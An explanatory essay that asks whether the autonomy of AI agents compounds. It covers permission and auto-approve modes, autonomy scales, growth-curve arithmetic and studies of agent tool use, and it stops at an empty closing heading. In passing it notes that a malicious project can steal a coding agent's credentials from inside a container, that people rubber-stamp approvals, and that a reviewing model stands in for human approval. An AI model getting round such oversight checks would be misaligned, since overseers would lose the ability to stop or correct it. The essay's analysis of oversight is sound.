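# Whether the autonomy of AI agents compounds, and how fast deployed agents are given more authority

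## What autonomy is, and what it would mean for it to compound

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, usually over several steps, towards a goal. Most current agents pair a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which writes text in reply) with software that turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. A chatbot can tell a programmer how to fix a bug, while an agent can edit the files to fix it. Software engineers adopted agents first, and companies now also sell them for customer service, sales, finance and research. Everyone who uses an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work.

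Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without human direction or checking in a given deployment. Some people argue that it compounds, growing faster over time, because each new tool makes stored memory and unsupervised work more valuable, and each success leads people to grant agents more autonomy, which brings further successes. If they are right, rules written for today's agents will soon be out of date; otherwise, autonomy may grow at a steady pace or stall. But people use both "compounds" and "autonomy" to mean several different things.

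### One repair, step by step

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads those files, edits them, and runs the tests again. Each of these six actions is a step. Most steps call a tool, which is software that lets the model read or change something outside the conversation. The model uses the result of each step in choosing the next.

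A turn is the work an agent does between a human message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic counts this as one turn however many tool calls it includes, so the repair takes six steps but one turn if the agent doesn't stop along the way. If the agent stops halfway to ask which of two repairs the developer prefers, the answer starts a second turn. A session is made up of turns, and a user's tenure is how long they have used the product, measured in time or in sessions.

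Each session starts without the history of earlier conversations, and memory is whatever carries over. In Claude Code, that is a file of instructions that the developer writes and notes that the agent saves about the developer's corrections and preferences. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes at the start of every session, so a correction the developer makes on Monday can still affect the agent's work on Tuesday.

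Approval is a person's yes or no to an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most edits to files and most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The repair above would take about three questions, two for the test runs and one for the edit. If the developer adds a rule that allows the test command, the agent no longer asks about the test runs. The rule stays in a settings file, so it is a standing permission, a grant that remains in force after the task for which someone gave it. If the developer also switches to a mode that accepts edits automatically, the agent completes the repair without asking anything, though its model, tools and skill at repairing programs haven't changed.

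Auto-approve is the general name for settings that let an agent act without asking a person to confirm each action. Other checks may still apply. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, and in August 2026 the company made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On those plans, new sessions with no other setting now start with a model's review instead of a person's approval.

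Approval is only one part of oversight, which is a person's ability to follow, stop, correct or reverse what an agent does. A developer who approves nothing in advance can still watch the screen and press Escape to stop the agent. Reversing what the agent has already done is harder. Claude Code saves copies of files before it edits them and can restore them, but those copies can't undo a change to a remote database.

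### What an agent can do, may do and does

Capability is what an agent can do when someone lets it try. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A five-hour horizon at 50 per cent means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may need far less time. The horizon does not measure whether any employer lets the model do those tasks.

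An agent's authority is what it is allowed to do, as set by the systems, data and actions open to it and the approvals it needs. People give an agent authority through delegation, which means handing it a task along with the permissions to carry it out. An agent's autonomy is how much it actually does without a person directing or checking it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate controls for two parts of authority. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which sets where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. Users can turn off approval prompts in any sandbox mode. With approvals set to "never", Codex can read files but not change them in read-only mode, and it has full access to the machine with the sandbox off. It doesn't ask for approval in either case, so counting only how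 often it asks would not reveal the difference in authority.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades an agent's independence separately from its permissions. At the lowest grade, A0, an agent only observes. At A1 it can propose actions, at A2 it can carry out a consequential action after a person approves, at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also pass limited authority to subordinate agents. An agent may have permission to take part in a payment but not to complete one alone.

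Members of the public seem to draw a similar line. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) presented scenarios from work and daily life to 289 American adults who had used AI. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting an agent do much of a task while people stayed involved or kept the final say. These are stated preferences about imagined agents, and may be a poor guide to what the same people would let a real agent do when they are busy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes from usage records that the model, the user and the product jointly produce an agent's autonomy, so permissions alone do not determine it.

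### Five levels, and the claim that autonomy is a choice

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely through the SAE levels of driving automation. For AI agents, it borrows the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the user.

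| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the user keeps | An example from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Invokes or approves every action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan, and both do parts of the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over | OpenAI's Operator product |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Can give feedback and request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
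| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses; can set in advance what needs approval | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues use one imaginary agent to show that the levels describe an agent's design rather than its skill. At every level it has the same model, the same tools (including a browser and code execution) and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. At L1 the agent leaves the planning to the user and suggests search terms when the user opens a browser. At L2 it drafts a plan, the user rewrites parts of it, and the two split the work. At L3 it runs the project and asks the user which literature to pursue. At L4 it needs the user for little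 more than a password or approval of the report's format. At L5 the user receives a finished report and cannot change the agent's course while it works.

Feng and colleagues conclude from this that developers can deliberately decide how much autonomy an agent has, separately from its capability and the environment it works in. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, or let a weak agent run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

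They grant, though, that capability influences autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares many such scales, describes an earlier one by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy rises with general ability, and higher levels become possible as systems improve. Anthropic cites the same work as treating autonomy as a separable choice at deployment. Both descriptions can be right if capability limits how much autonomy makes sense and people choose a level within that limit. An owner has little reason to run an agent at L5 if it fails at half its tasks, unless the failures do no harm, but can keep an agent at L1 even if it never fails.

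If autonomy is even partly a choice, rising capability is not evidence of rising autonomy unless there is also evidence that people choose to give agents more autonomy as capability rises.

Levels on these scales are not directly comparable. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* runs from systems that carry out a single automated task to systems that perform all tasks without oversight, so it measures breadth of skill as well as autonomy. An agent that plans everything itself but needs approval for each consequential action is at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, one level below the top, but would be at A2, the middle level, on the scale from A0 to A4.

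### Cases that strain the definitions

A script that copies a company's database to a backup disk at two every morning runs without anyone watching it. It is not an AI agent, but it would score higher than most products on the market if autonomy were measured by hours without human involvement. It has the authority and the capability to do only one thing. Human direction and human checking usually go together, but here a programmer dictated every line in advance and no one looks at the result. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case with AI, an agent that has only a calculator and works through sums in the background all day. They rate its autonomy high but its "agency", their word for the capacity to form and carry out intentions, low because it has so few tools. Anthropic's informal definition puts more weight on whether an agent makes its own decisions about what to do and how, and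 by that definition the backup script has almost no autonomy. Unattended running time is a poor measure of autonomy unless the work involves choices.

An agent might have administrator credentials that let it delete every account in a company, but have to ask before each action. It has enormous reach but little autonomy, at least while the person approving its requests reads them. If that person starts approving them unread, the agent's autonomy in practice rises nearly to that of an agent that never asks, even though the written rules haven't changed. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of L4. They also point out that an agent that can earn money unaided and one that needs a single click from its user to do so pose similar risks, whatever their levels.

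An agent on auto-approve in a sealed test environment has high autonomy and wide authority inside that environment, but almost no authority outside it. Anthropic reserves the Claude Code mode that skips permission checks for isolated containers and virtual machines, and Feng and colleagues think L5 may be justified where consequences cannot leave a closed environment. How safe this is depends on how well the environment is sealed. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in there, including Codex's own credentials. Counting sealed test runs together with runs on live systems overstates how much autonomy people have granted where mistakes can cause harm.

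Auto mode raises a newer difficulty because Feng and colleagues let the "user" be another AI system, so an agent that answers to another model could count as closely supervised. Under a definition that refers to people, the same agent acts with no human checking, however good the reviewing model is. The human definition seems better for studying how much authority people hand over, as long as readers don't take "no person checked" to mean "nothing checked".

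### Five things "compounds" can mean

Sometimes the claim that autonomy compounds means that the factors behind it multiply one another at a single moment. Suppose, crudely, that the amount of useful work an agent can do alone equals its number of tools times a score for its memory. With four tools and a memory score of 3, the product is 12, and a fifth tool adds 3. With a memory score of 6, the fifth tool adds 6. This interaction is real, but it doesn't produce growth by itself. If tools and memory stop improving, the product stops growing. If each starts at 1 and rises by 1 a month, the product runs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The additions get larger, but the growth doesn't compound, because its rate falls every month, from 300 per cent to 125, 78 and 56.

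In the strict sense, autonomy compounds when the amount added in each period is proportional to the amount already there. The equation is dA/dt = kA, where A is the level of autonomy on some measure, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. Then A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by k. At k = 0.1 a month, A doubles about every seven months, whether it starts at 10 or 1,000. The equation does not specify why A grows. The total number of unsupervised actions on an AI company's servers could follow it simply because the number of customers keeps doubling, even if each customer supervises as closely as before.

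Autonomy is in a feedback loop if its present level causes the next increase. For example, an agent finishes its tasks, so its user checks less and the agent takes on longer tasks. When those succeed, the user checks less again. Loops vary in strength, however, and many of them fade. If 10 extra minutes of unsupervised work lead the user to allow another 5, and those 5 lead to another 2.5, the total gain approaches 20 minutes but never exceeds it. One way to model the range of possibilities is dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is the level of autonomy. Growth is exponential if p equals 1, slower than any exponential if p is below 1, and faster if p is above 1. In the last case, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must stop holding before then. Showing that a loop exists is therefore not enough to predict the shape of growth, which depends on how strong the loop is at higher levels of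 autonomy.

People also say that autonomy compounds when they mean that it ratchets, so authority can widen but seldom narrows. The rule that allowed the test command in the repair above is a small part of such a ratchet, because it lasts until someone remembers to delete it. If a team gives its agent access to one more system each quarter and never withdraws any, the agent's authority ratchets but grows linearly. Authority that has grown exponentially for a year may not ratchet at all, since an administrator could revoke it in an afternoon by changing the settings. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This would work against ratchets because a new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to make the case again.

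Lastly, errors compound over steps, as Feng and colleagues note of agents that run with no user intervention. In this sense of compounding, the damage or the chance of failure grows, which is a reason to limit autonomy by keeping people in the loop.

Proving one of these does not prove another. An argument that goes from "tools and memory multiply" to "autonomy will grow exponentially" also needs a premise about how fast tools, memory and the willingness to use them improve over time.

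### Why early growth looks the same on every curve

A company might record how long its agents work, on average, between human checks, and find that it is 10 minutes at the start and 12 a month later. Three curves fit both readings exactly: a straight line that adds 2 minutes a month, an exponential that adds 20 per cent a month, and a logistic curve, which starts out much like an exponential but levels off, here at 40 minutes.

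| Month | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 18 | 20.7 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 22 | 29.9 | 24.0 |
| 12 | 34 | 89.2 | 34.9 |
| 24 | 58 | 795 | 39.7 |

After two months the three differ by less than half a minute. After two years, one company's agents work for an hour between checks, another's for more than 13 hours, and the last's for 40 minutes. The logistic curve resembles the exponential one at first because its equation is dA/dt = rA(1 − A/L), where r is a constant and L is the ceiling. While A is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the growth rate.

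Two readings, even if exact, are not enough to distinguish these curves. A straight line and an exponential each have two adjustable numbers, so both can fit the two readings perfectly. A logistic curve has three, so endlessly many logistic curves fit them too. If each reading could also be off by 5 per cent either way, a single reading in month two would not distinguish any of the curves, and no single reading in the first year would distinguish the straight line from the logistic. Those two nearly meet again around month twelve, just before the logistic flattens.

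With more dates, the test is to compare each reading with the one before it. Constant differences indicate linear growth, while constant ratios indicate exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In the logistic series, the monthly ratios fall from the start (1.20, 1.18, 1.17, 1.15), while the differences rise from 2.0 to about 2.5 around month five and then decline. The differences peak when the curve is halfway to its ceiling, so an observer who sees only the first half has good reason to report accelerating growth.

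Linear and exponential growth can fit the same two data points and still give very different forecasts. Anthropic reported that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, ending in early January 2026. If we take the endpoints as 25 and 45 minutes and extend the trend for another year, linear growth gives 125 minutes and exponential growth gives nearly eight hours. Anthropic's full series, a rolling seven-day average, has many more points than these two, and it fell somewhat after mid-January, which fits neither curve.

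Some measures of autonomy cannot compound for long because they are shares, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule letting the agent run some kind of shell command without asking, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. If that growth were linear, the share would reach 59.5 per cent after ten weeks. If it compounded from the same initial rate, the share would reach 60.0 per cent, a difference too small to detect from rounded figures. Either way, growth must slow, because even at a steady 5 points every five weeks the share would pass 100 per cent in about a year.

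### What evidence of compounding would need

To show that autonomy compounds, we would first need a single, consistent measure on which doubling is meaningful. Minutes between checks qualify because they have a true zero and equal units. The five autonomy levels have neither, so L4 is not twice L2, and a series of levels can't show exponential growth. Anthropic has a model rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, but it treats the scores as comparative indicators, so they can't show exponential growth either. Even minutes can mislead, because a model that finishes the same job in half the time halves the measurement, though nobody has reduced its authority.

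Two proposals would measure autonomy more consistently. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein, Bansal and colleagues (2025) score the code that operates an agent, without running the agent. In principle, a researcher could apply the same scheme to old and new versions. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact. They would instead test an agent on a set of tasks, first alone and then with increasing human help, and record the least help it needs to pass. The result is useful, but it is closer to a measure of capability than of the design choice they set out to capture, because an agent that passes alone counts as L5 even if its owner makes it ask permission for everything.

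The readings must also come from the same population. Say a product has 100 experienced users who let their agents run for 60 minutes between checks. If 100 beginners join and allow 10 minutes each, the average falls from 60 minutes to 35, even though no one changed their behavior. A similar shift may explain why Claude Code's longest turns got shorter, because its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic also suspects that people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Following the same users over time, or comparing users who have used the product for equally long, avoids the problem.

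Autonomy must be measured on at least three dates to tell a straight line from an exponential, even with perfect data, and on at least four to test a logistic. Measurements that contain error require more dates. Whoever keeps the series should also log every change of default. When Anthropic made auto mode the starting setting in August 2026, many people's agents could begin to work with fewer human approvals on the same day. A jump that comes from a vendor's decision is weak evidence about whether autonomy compounds.

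That leaves the mechanism, the link from the present level of autonomy to the next increase. Comparing two teams tests it faster than waiting for a curve to bend. If autonomy compounds at 20 per cent a month, a team whose agents work for 10 minutes between checks should add 2 minutes next month, and a team whose agents work for 30 should add 6. If both are responding to some outside push, such as a new model that makes everyone a little bolder, each might add 2. With a ceiling at 40 minutes, as in the logistic example, the second team would add slightly less than 2. However, teams that already grant more autonomy may have easier work or better engineers, and would have moved faster anyway. An experimenter could address this by raising the limit for randomly chosen teams and measuring how much further those teams chose to go afterwards.

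## The argument that tools, memory and unsupervised steps multiply one another

One candidate for that mechanism comes from counting. An agent with more tools has more choices at every step, and choices multiply from one step to the next, so a small addition seems to open up a great deal. In full, the argument is:

1. An agent with k tools that takes n steps can reach up to kⁿ different sequences of actions.
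2. Memory carries results and context into later tasks, so the agent can build on earlier work instead of starting again.
3. When people check less often, the agent can run longer sequences before anyone intervenes.
4. Therefore, adding to any one of the three (tools, memory or unsupervised steps) makes the other two worth more.

With five tools and ten steps, the formula gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences. A sixth tool raises that to about 60 million, about six times as many. But if a person has to approve the work every two steps, the agent has only 25 possible sequences between approvals, and a sixth tool raises that to just 36, less than one and a half times as many.

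Ten steps is a realistic figure. Stein's (2026) study for the UK AI Security Institute, *How are AI agents used?*, cites a survey in which 68 per cent of people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

### What the count leaves out

The number of possible sequences is a poor measure of autonomy, even though the arithmetic is right, because most of the sequences are useless. An agent that repairs a failing test in six steps with five tools has 15,625 sequences to choose from, but nearly all of them make no sense, such as those that edit a file before finding out what is wrong. If only two of the five tools make sense at each step, a ten-step job has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sensible sequences. If only one does, there is one sensible sequence, however long the job. Adding a sixth tool that never makes sense for the job leaves these figures unchanged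 but adds about 51 million to the count of possible ten-step sequences.

Other sequences break a rule. If a company forbids its agent to use the email tool, one of the five, it rules out 89 per cent of the sequences. The ban makes no difference to an agent that only edits code.

The number of tools, k, is hard to define. Stein distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, which can control a web browser or run any code. An agent whose only tool runs code has k = 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the formula implies that it has no choices. Yet it can do far more than an agent with five narrow tools. Counting every possible command as a separate tool doesn't help, because then k has no limit.

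Memory doesn't fit the formula either. Two tasks of ten steps each allow 5²⁰ sequences whether or not the agent remembers the first task during the second. Memory changes which sequence the agent picks. If it noted on Monday that the tests need a running database, it can start the database first on Tuesday, while an agent without the note might spend three steps finding out. The benefit here is that the agent needs fewer steps.

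Regular approvals don't reduce the total number of possible sequences either. Five stretches with 25 sequences each still combine into 25⁵, the same 9.8 million. But approvals let a person stop the agent after two steps instead of ten, so premise 3 is the only one about autonomy itself.

Stein separates the factors in a similar way. An agent's tools define its "action space", the set of actions it can take. Its memory and underlying model determine how complex a goal it can pursue. Its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. Alexa and Siri ask the user for input at most steps because their makers configured them to, and adding tools wouldn't change that.

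A more useful measure would include success. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy as the highest level at which its success rate meets a threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent, an agent that succeeds 95, 88 and 60 per cent of the time at levels one, two and three is at level two, and adding irrelevant tools won't change that. This measures capability, because it ignores what people let the agent do. But anyone making the argument must at least show that new tools raise an agent's level, and they can't show that by counting sequences.

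### When a tool replaces steps

Premise 4 assumes that the three factors are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable, but they can also be substitutes, where more of one makes the others less necessary. Suppose a sixth tool does in one step what used to take five, as when an airline's booking system accepts a single request instead of a series of clicks. A ten-step job that includes those five steps now takes six, and the count falls from 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) to 6⁶ (46,656). The agent does the same job in fewer steps, but the number meant to represent its autonomy falls by more than 99 per cent.

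A tool can complement an agent's memory and unsupervised steps or substitute for them, depending on the tool and the job. A payment tool is more useful to an agent that remembers suppliers' account numbers, while a tool that exports a finished report in one step makes a long unsupervised run less useful.

### A product, a mean and a minimum

Even if the factors are complements, they can combine in several ways. Suppose an agent scores 8 for tools, 4 for memory and 2 for unsupervised steps. Its overall autonomy could be 64 (the product of the scores), 4 (their geometric mean, or the cube root of the product) or 2 (the lowest score, if the scarcest factor sets the limit).

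| Change | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (8, 4, 2) | 64 | 4 | 2 |
| Double tools | 128 | 5.04 | 2 |
| Double unsupervised steps | 128 | 5.04 | 4 |
| Double all three | 512 | 8 | 4 |

Doubling all three factors multiplies the result by eight in the product model but only by two with the geometric mean. The factors are complements in both models, meaning that increasing one adds more when another is larger. If an agent has twice as many unsupervised steps, doubling its tools adds 128 to the product instead of 64, and 1.31 to the mean instead of 1.04. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if improving all three factors brings only a proportional gain.

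If the smallest of the three factors limits autonomy, more tools do not increase the autonomy of an agent that has to stop and ask every two steps. Someone has to let it run longer without supervision first, and after that memory becomes a limit too.

The geometric mean of the three factors is the cube root of their product, so both rank agents in the same order and a ranking cannot show which is right. To find out, researchers would need to measure autonomy in a unit with its own meaning, such as hours of work completed per week without a check. They could then test whether doubling all three factors doubles the hours, as the geometric mean implies, or multiplies them by eight, as the product implies.

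### From multiplication to growth over time

All three models describe a single moment, so whether the product compounds depends on how the factors grow. If each factor rises by a fixed amount every month, the product doesn't compound, as with the tools and memory scores earlier. If each grows by 5 per cent a month, the product grows by 15.8 per cent a month and the geometric mean by 5 per cent. Multiplying the factors raises the product's growth rate, but the growth is exponential only because the factors were already growing exponentially.

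The formula kⁿ is only an apparent exception, because the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially while the agent's step limit rises by one at a time. If an agent keeps its five tools and a person allows it one more step each month, the number of sequences grows fivefold every month, but the limit rises only from 10 steps to 11, and then to 12.

Stein found about 4,888 public agent tools in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold rise. If each agent's own set of tools had grown as fast, the number of possible ten-step sequences would have risen by a factor of 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion. That is far too large to be a plausible estimate of how much more autonomous agents became in those thirteen months.

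### A ten-axis scale

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes a formal measure that uses multiplication. It is modelled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract, and it scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes. The autonomy score is based on how many actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap. The other axes include memory, tools, planning, coordination and self-revision.

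The index is a weighted geometric mean, C = (∏ xʷ)^(1/W), where x is the score on an axis, w is that axis's weight and W is the sum of the weights. A zero on any axis makes the index zero, which penalises lopsided systems. By default, the weights add up to 10, and autonomy, memory and tools have a weight of 1 each. Doubling one of those three scores therefore raises the index by about 7 per cent, and doubling all three raises it by 23 per cent, far less than kⁿ would give. The tools axis also counts the number of tool categories on a logarithmic scale, so each new category adds less than the last.

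The paper's larger claim is a theorem that an agent at level 3, which Chojecki calls "baby AGI" (artificial general intelligence), will improve itself to full AGI and then superintelligence using a finite amount of resources. The theorem assumes that the agent's rate of self-improvement keeps climbing towards its maximum, that spending never falls below some minimum, that every axis below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate, and that the agent's margin over human experts keeps growing until it is large enough. Given these assumptions, much of the proof consists of dividing the distance an axis still has to rise by its minimum rate. For example, an axis at 0.7 that gains at least 0.01 per unit of resources will reach 0.9 within 20 units.

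So the theorem assumes the growth that someone who doubts compounding would want explained. The proof doesn't derive this growth from tools, memory and autonomy making one another more valuable. Taken literally, the first assumption also can't hold indefinitely, because the index can't exceed 1 but eventually would if its rate of improvement never fell.

Chojecki tested no real agents and labels the paper's example scores as synthetic. One imaginary system has a self-revision score of 0.00 and an overall index of 0.40, though by the paper's formula the index should be zero. The 0.40 matches a plain average of the system's nine listed scores, in which the factors don't interact.

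### A habit that is supposed to compound

Amazon advises developers who use its coding agent, Kiro, to ask how to prevent a repeat whenever the agent makes a mistake or interrupts them unnecessarily. The remedy might be a written rule, a saved procedure, a new tool or wider access to a system. Amazon says each remedy extends the agent's autonomy and that "over time, this habit compounds". It sells the product and offers no data to support the claim, but many developers will recognise the experience.

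Developers fix the most common causes of interruption first, so each later fix removes fewer interruptions, but the time between interruptions can still grow quickly. Suppose an agent starts with one interruption per hour of work. In one case, each cause of interruption is half as common as the one before it. In the other, there are 1,000 causes, and the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on.

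| Causes fixed | Hours between interruptions, halving causes | Hours between interruptions, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.39 |

If each cause of failure is half as common as the one before it, fixing the most common remaining cause doubles how long the agent can run unsupervised, so the gains compound with each fix. This compounding fades almost at once when there is a long tail of rare causes. Software work probably has something of a long tail, because odd one-off problems keep turning up and an agent that takes on new kinds of work meets new causes of failure.

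Even in the favourable case, where each fix doubles the length of an unsupervised run, that length grows only linearly with the hours worked, because the developer learns of a problem only when it interrupts the run. The fixes come after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours of work in total and lengthen the run to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, always one hour more than the total worked so far. A developer could speed this up by foreseeing problems, or by running many agents so that problems appear sooner.

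Some of the accumulated fixes also lose their value. According to the same guidance, whenever a new model arrives, developers should reconsider whether they still need the workarounds they built for the old one.

### What two large studies can separate

Researchers could test how the factors combine by giving the same tasks to eight versions of an agent, covering every combination of few or many tools, memory on or off, and a low or high limit on steps. Suppose the basic version completes 20 per cent of the tasks, the one with more tools 25 per cent, and the one with more steps 30 per cent. A version with both improvements should complete 35 per cent if their effects add, or 37.5 per cent if they multiply. A result below 35 per cent would suggest that tools and steps partly replace each other. Telling 35 from 37.5 per cent reliably would take thousands of tasks per version, which is expensive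 when each task takes an agent minutes or hours.

Two large studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither varied tools, memory and unsupervised steps separately. The first, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), comes from Perplexity, which offers an AI search engine called Search and an agent called Computer that can run code, create files, operate websites and delegate work to other agents. The study compared 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person had typed nearly identical opening requests into both products. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, 48 times as long as Search, which averaged 33 seconds. The median was 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search.

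A 48-fold difference could come from three factors that each multiply the work by about 3.6, or from one factor alone. Computer and Search differ in their tools, the number of steps they take and much else, and a comparison of whole products can't separate the effects of these differences. Yang and colleagues also included only Computer sessions that used at least one tool for carrying out work, which excludes sessions where Computer behaved much like Search. Some of the difference also comes from longer conversations, with 5.3 user messages per Computer session against 2.8 per Search session.

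Computer stopped to wait for the user in 38 per cent of sessions, compared with 0.8 per cent for Search. It asked for approval in 24.2 per cent and asked an open clarifying question in 16.9 per cent. An agent that can change things has more reasons to ask permission. Premise 4 does not account for the possibility that new tools will therefore shorten an agent's unsupervised runs unless someone also loosens the approval rules.

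Yang and colleagues also estimate that each additional step by Computer saves another 2.39 minutes compared with a person who has only Search and does the rest by hand. A constant saving per step would suggest that steps add up instead of multiplying, but the study's method largely guaranteed that result. The researchers assigned a fixed number of minutes to each kind of action, such as 5 for a terminal command and 15 for writing a new file, instead of timing people doing the manual work. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* also points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competitor's product.

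Stein's study is independent of the companies that sell agents, but it covers only tools. It examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with 81 per cent of the labels they checked. The share of downloads going to tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months. The number of published packages with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

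Agents could therefore do more kinds of things, and more consequential ones, if their owners let them. The study doesn't show how many tools a typical agent has or how long it runs without a check. A downloaded package may never be used, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 packages to download figures.

The trend in those downloads is also as consistent with tools replacing one another as with tools multiplying one another's effects. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and an agent that can operate a browser needs fewer tools for individual websites. About two-thirds of the published tools were for software and other IT work, so many of the new ones probably do jobs that older ones already did.

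One of Stein's findings points to a possible feedback loop. The share of new packages that showed signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. If agents make tools for other agents, an increase in tools could lead to further increases, though more tools would still not mean fewer checks.

### Several agents at once

With several agents, the supervisor's time provides a better argument for multiplication than the number of possible action sequences. Three agents that each take ten steps with five tools have 5³⁰ joint sequences, far more than a single agent has, but most of them are still useless.

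If each check takes a person 5 minutes and agents run for 30 minutes between checks, one person can look after at most seven agents, with six working while the person checks the seventh. If the agents run for 60 minutes, the person can look after 13, with 12 working. Doubling the unsupervised run doubles the total work, and halving the time each check takes would double it again. The number of agents working equals the length of a run divided by the length of a check, so the gains from longer runs and faster checks multiply.

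However, this is still multiplication at one moment. It also requires enough separate jobs to keep 12 agents busy, and checks that still take 5 minutes when there is twice as much work to check. If checking an hour's work takes 10 minutes, one person can again supervise only six agents.

Agents that delegate to sub-agents can also multiply in number. If every agent hands work to three others, there are 3 agents at the first level below the top, 9 at the second and 81 at the fourth. These agents actually exist, unlike the hypothetical sequences counted by kⁿ, but they help only if the job can be divided among them. If two hours of a ten-hour job have to be done in order, no number of agents can finish it in less than two hours, so the greatest possible speed-up is fivefold.

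Chojecki's scale allows for such limits when measuring the benefit of teamwork. It compares a team with a single agent on the same total budget and measures how much of the gap between the single agent's score and a perfect score the team closes. If the agent scores 0.6 out of 1 and the team scores 0.8, the team has closed half the gap. The scale then deducts for teams that get stuck or talk without acting.

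People can also be the limit. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues of more than 100,000 software developers. Autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180 per cent, but projects rose by 50 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. That looks more like the minimum model than the product model. Once agents write code faster, another part of the process, such as human review, limits how much of it gets released.

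### When the factors do multiply

The argument is strongest when a job needs tools, memory and unsupervised steps, and the agent is short of more than one of them. For example, an agent might match a company's invoices to its bank payments. If it can read the bank records but can't remember which reference each supplier uses, it has to ask about most invoices, so letting it take more steps unsupervised helps little. If it remembers the references but can't read the bank records, it can't match anything. When it can do both, each extra unsupervised step helps it clear more invoices.

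A task also has to be long enough to be worth delegating. Yang and colleagues model the cost of a task as a fixed cost plus a cost per step. They assume that delegating to an agent has a higher fixed cost, because the user has to specify the task and review the result, but a lower cost per step. If delegating adds 12 minutes of setup and review but saves 2 minutes per step, it saves time only on tasks of more than six steps. For shorter tasks, better memory and looser approvals may make no difference to whether anyone uses the agent.

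Then the agent has to stay reliable as its runs get longer. If it posts one invoice to the wrong account at step 20 and relies on that entry for the next 80 steps, the extra steps make the error worse.

Each success may persuade the company to give the agent more access, but the company has a limited number of invoices. Once the agent can clear them all without help, longer runs and better memory add nothing unless someone gives it a different job.

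## How errors over many steps limit unsupervised work

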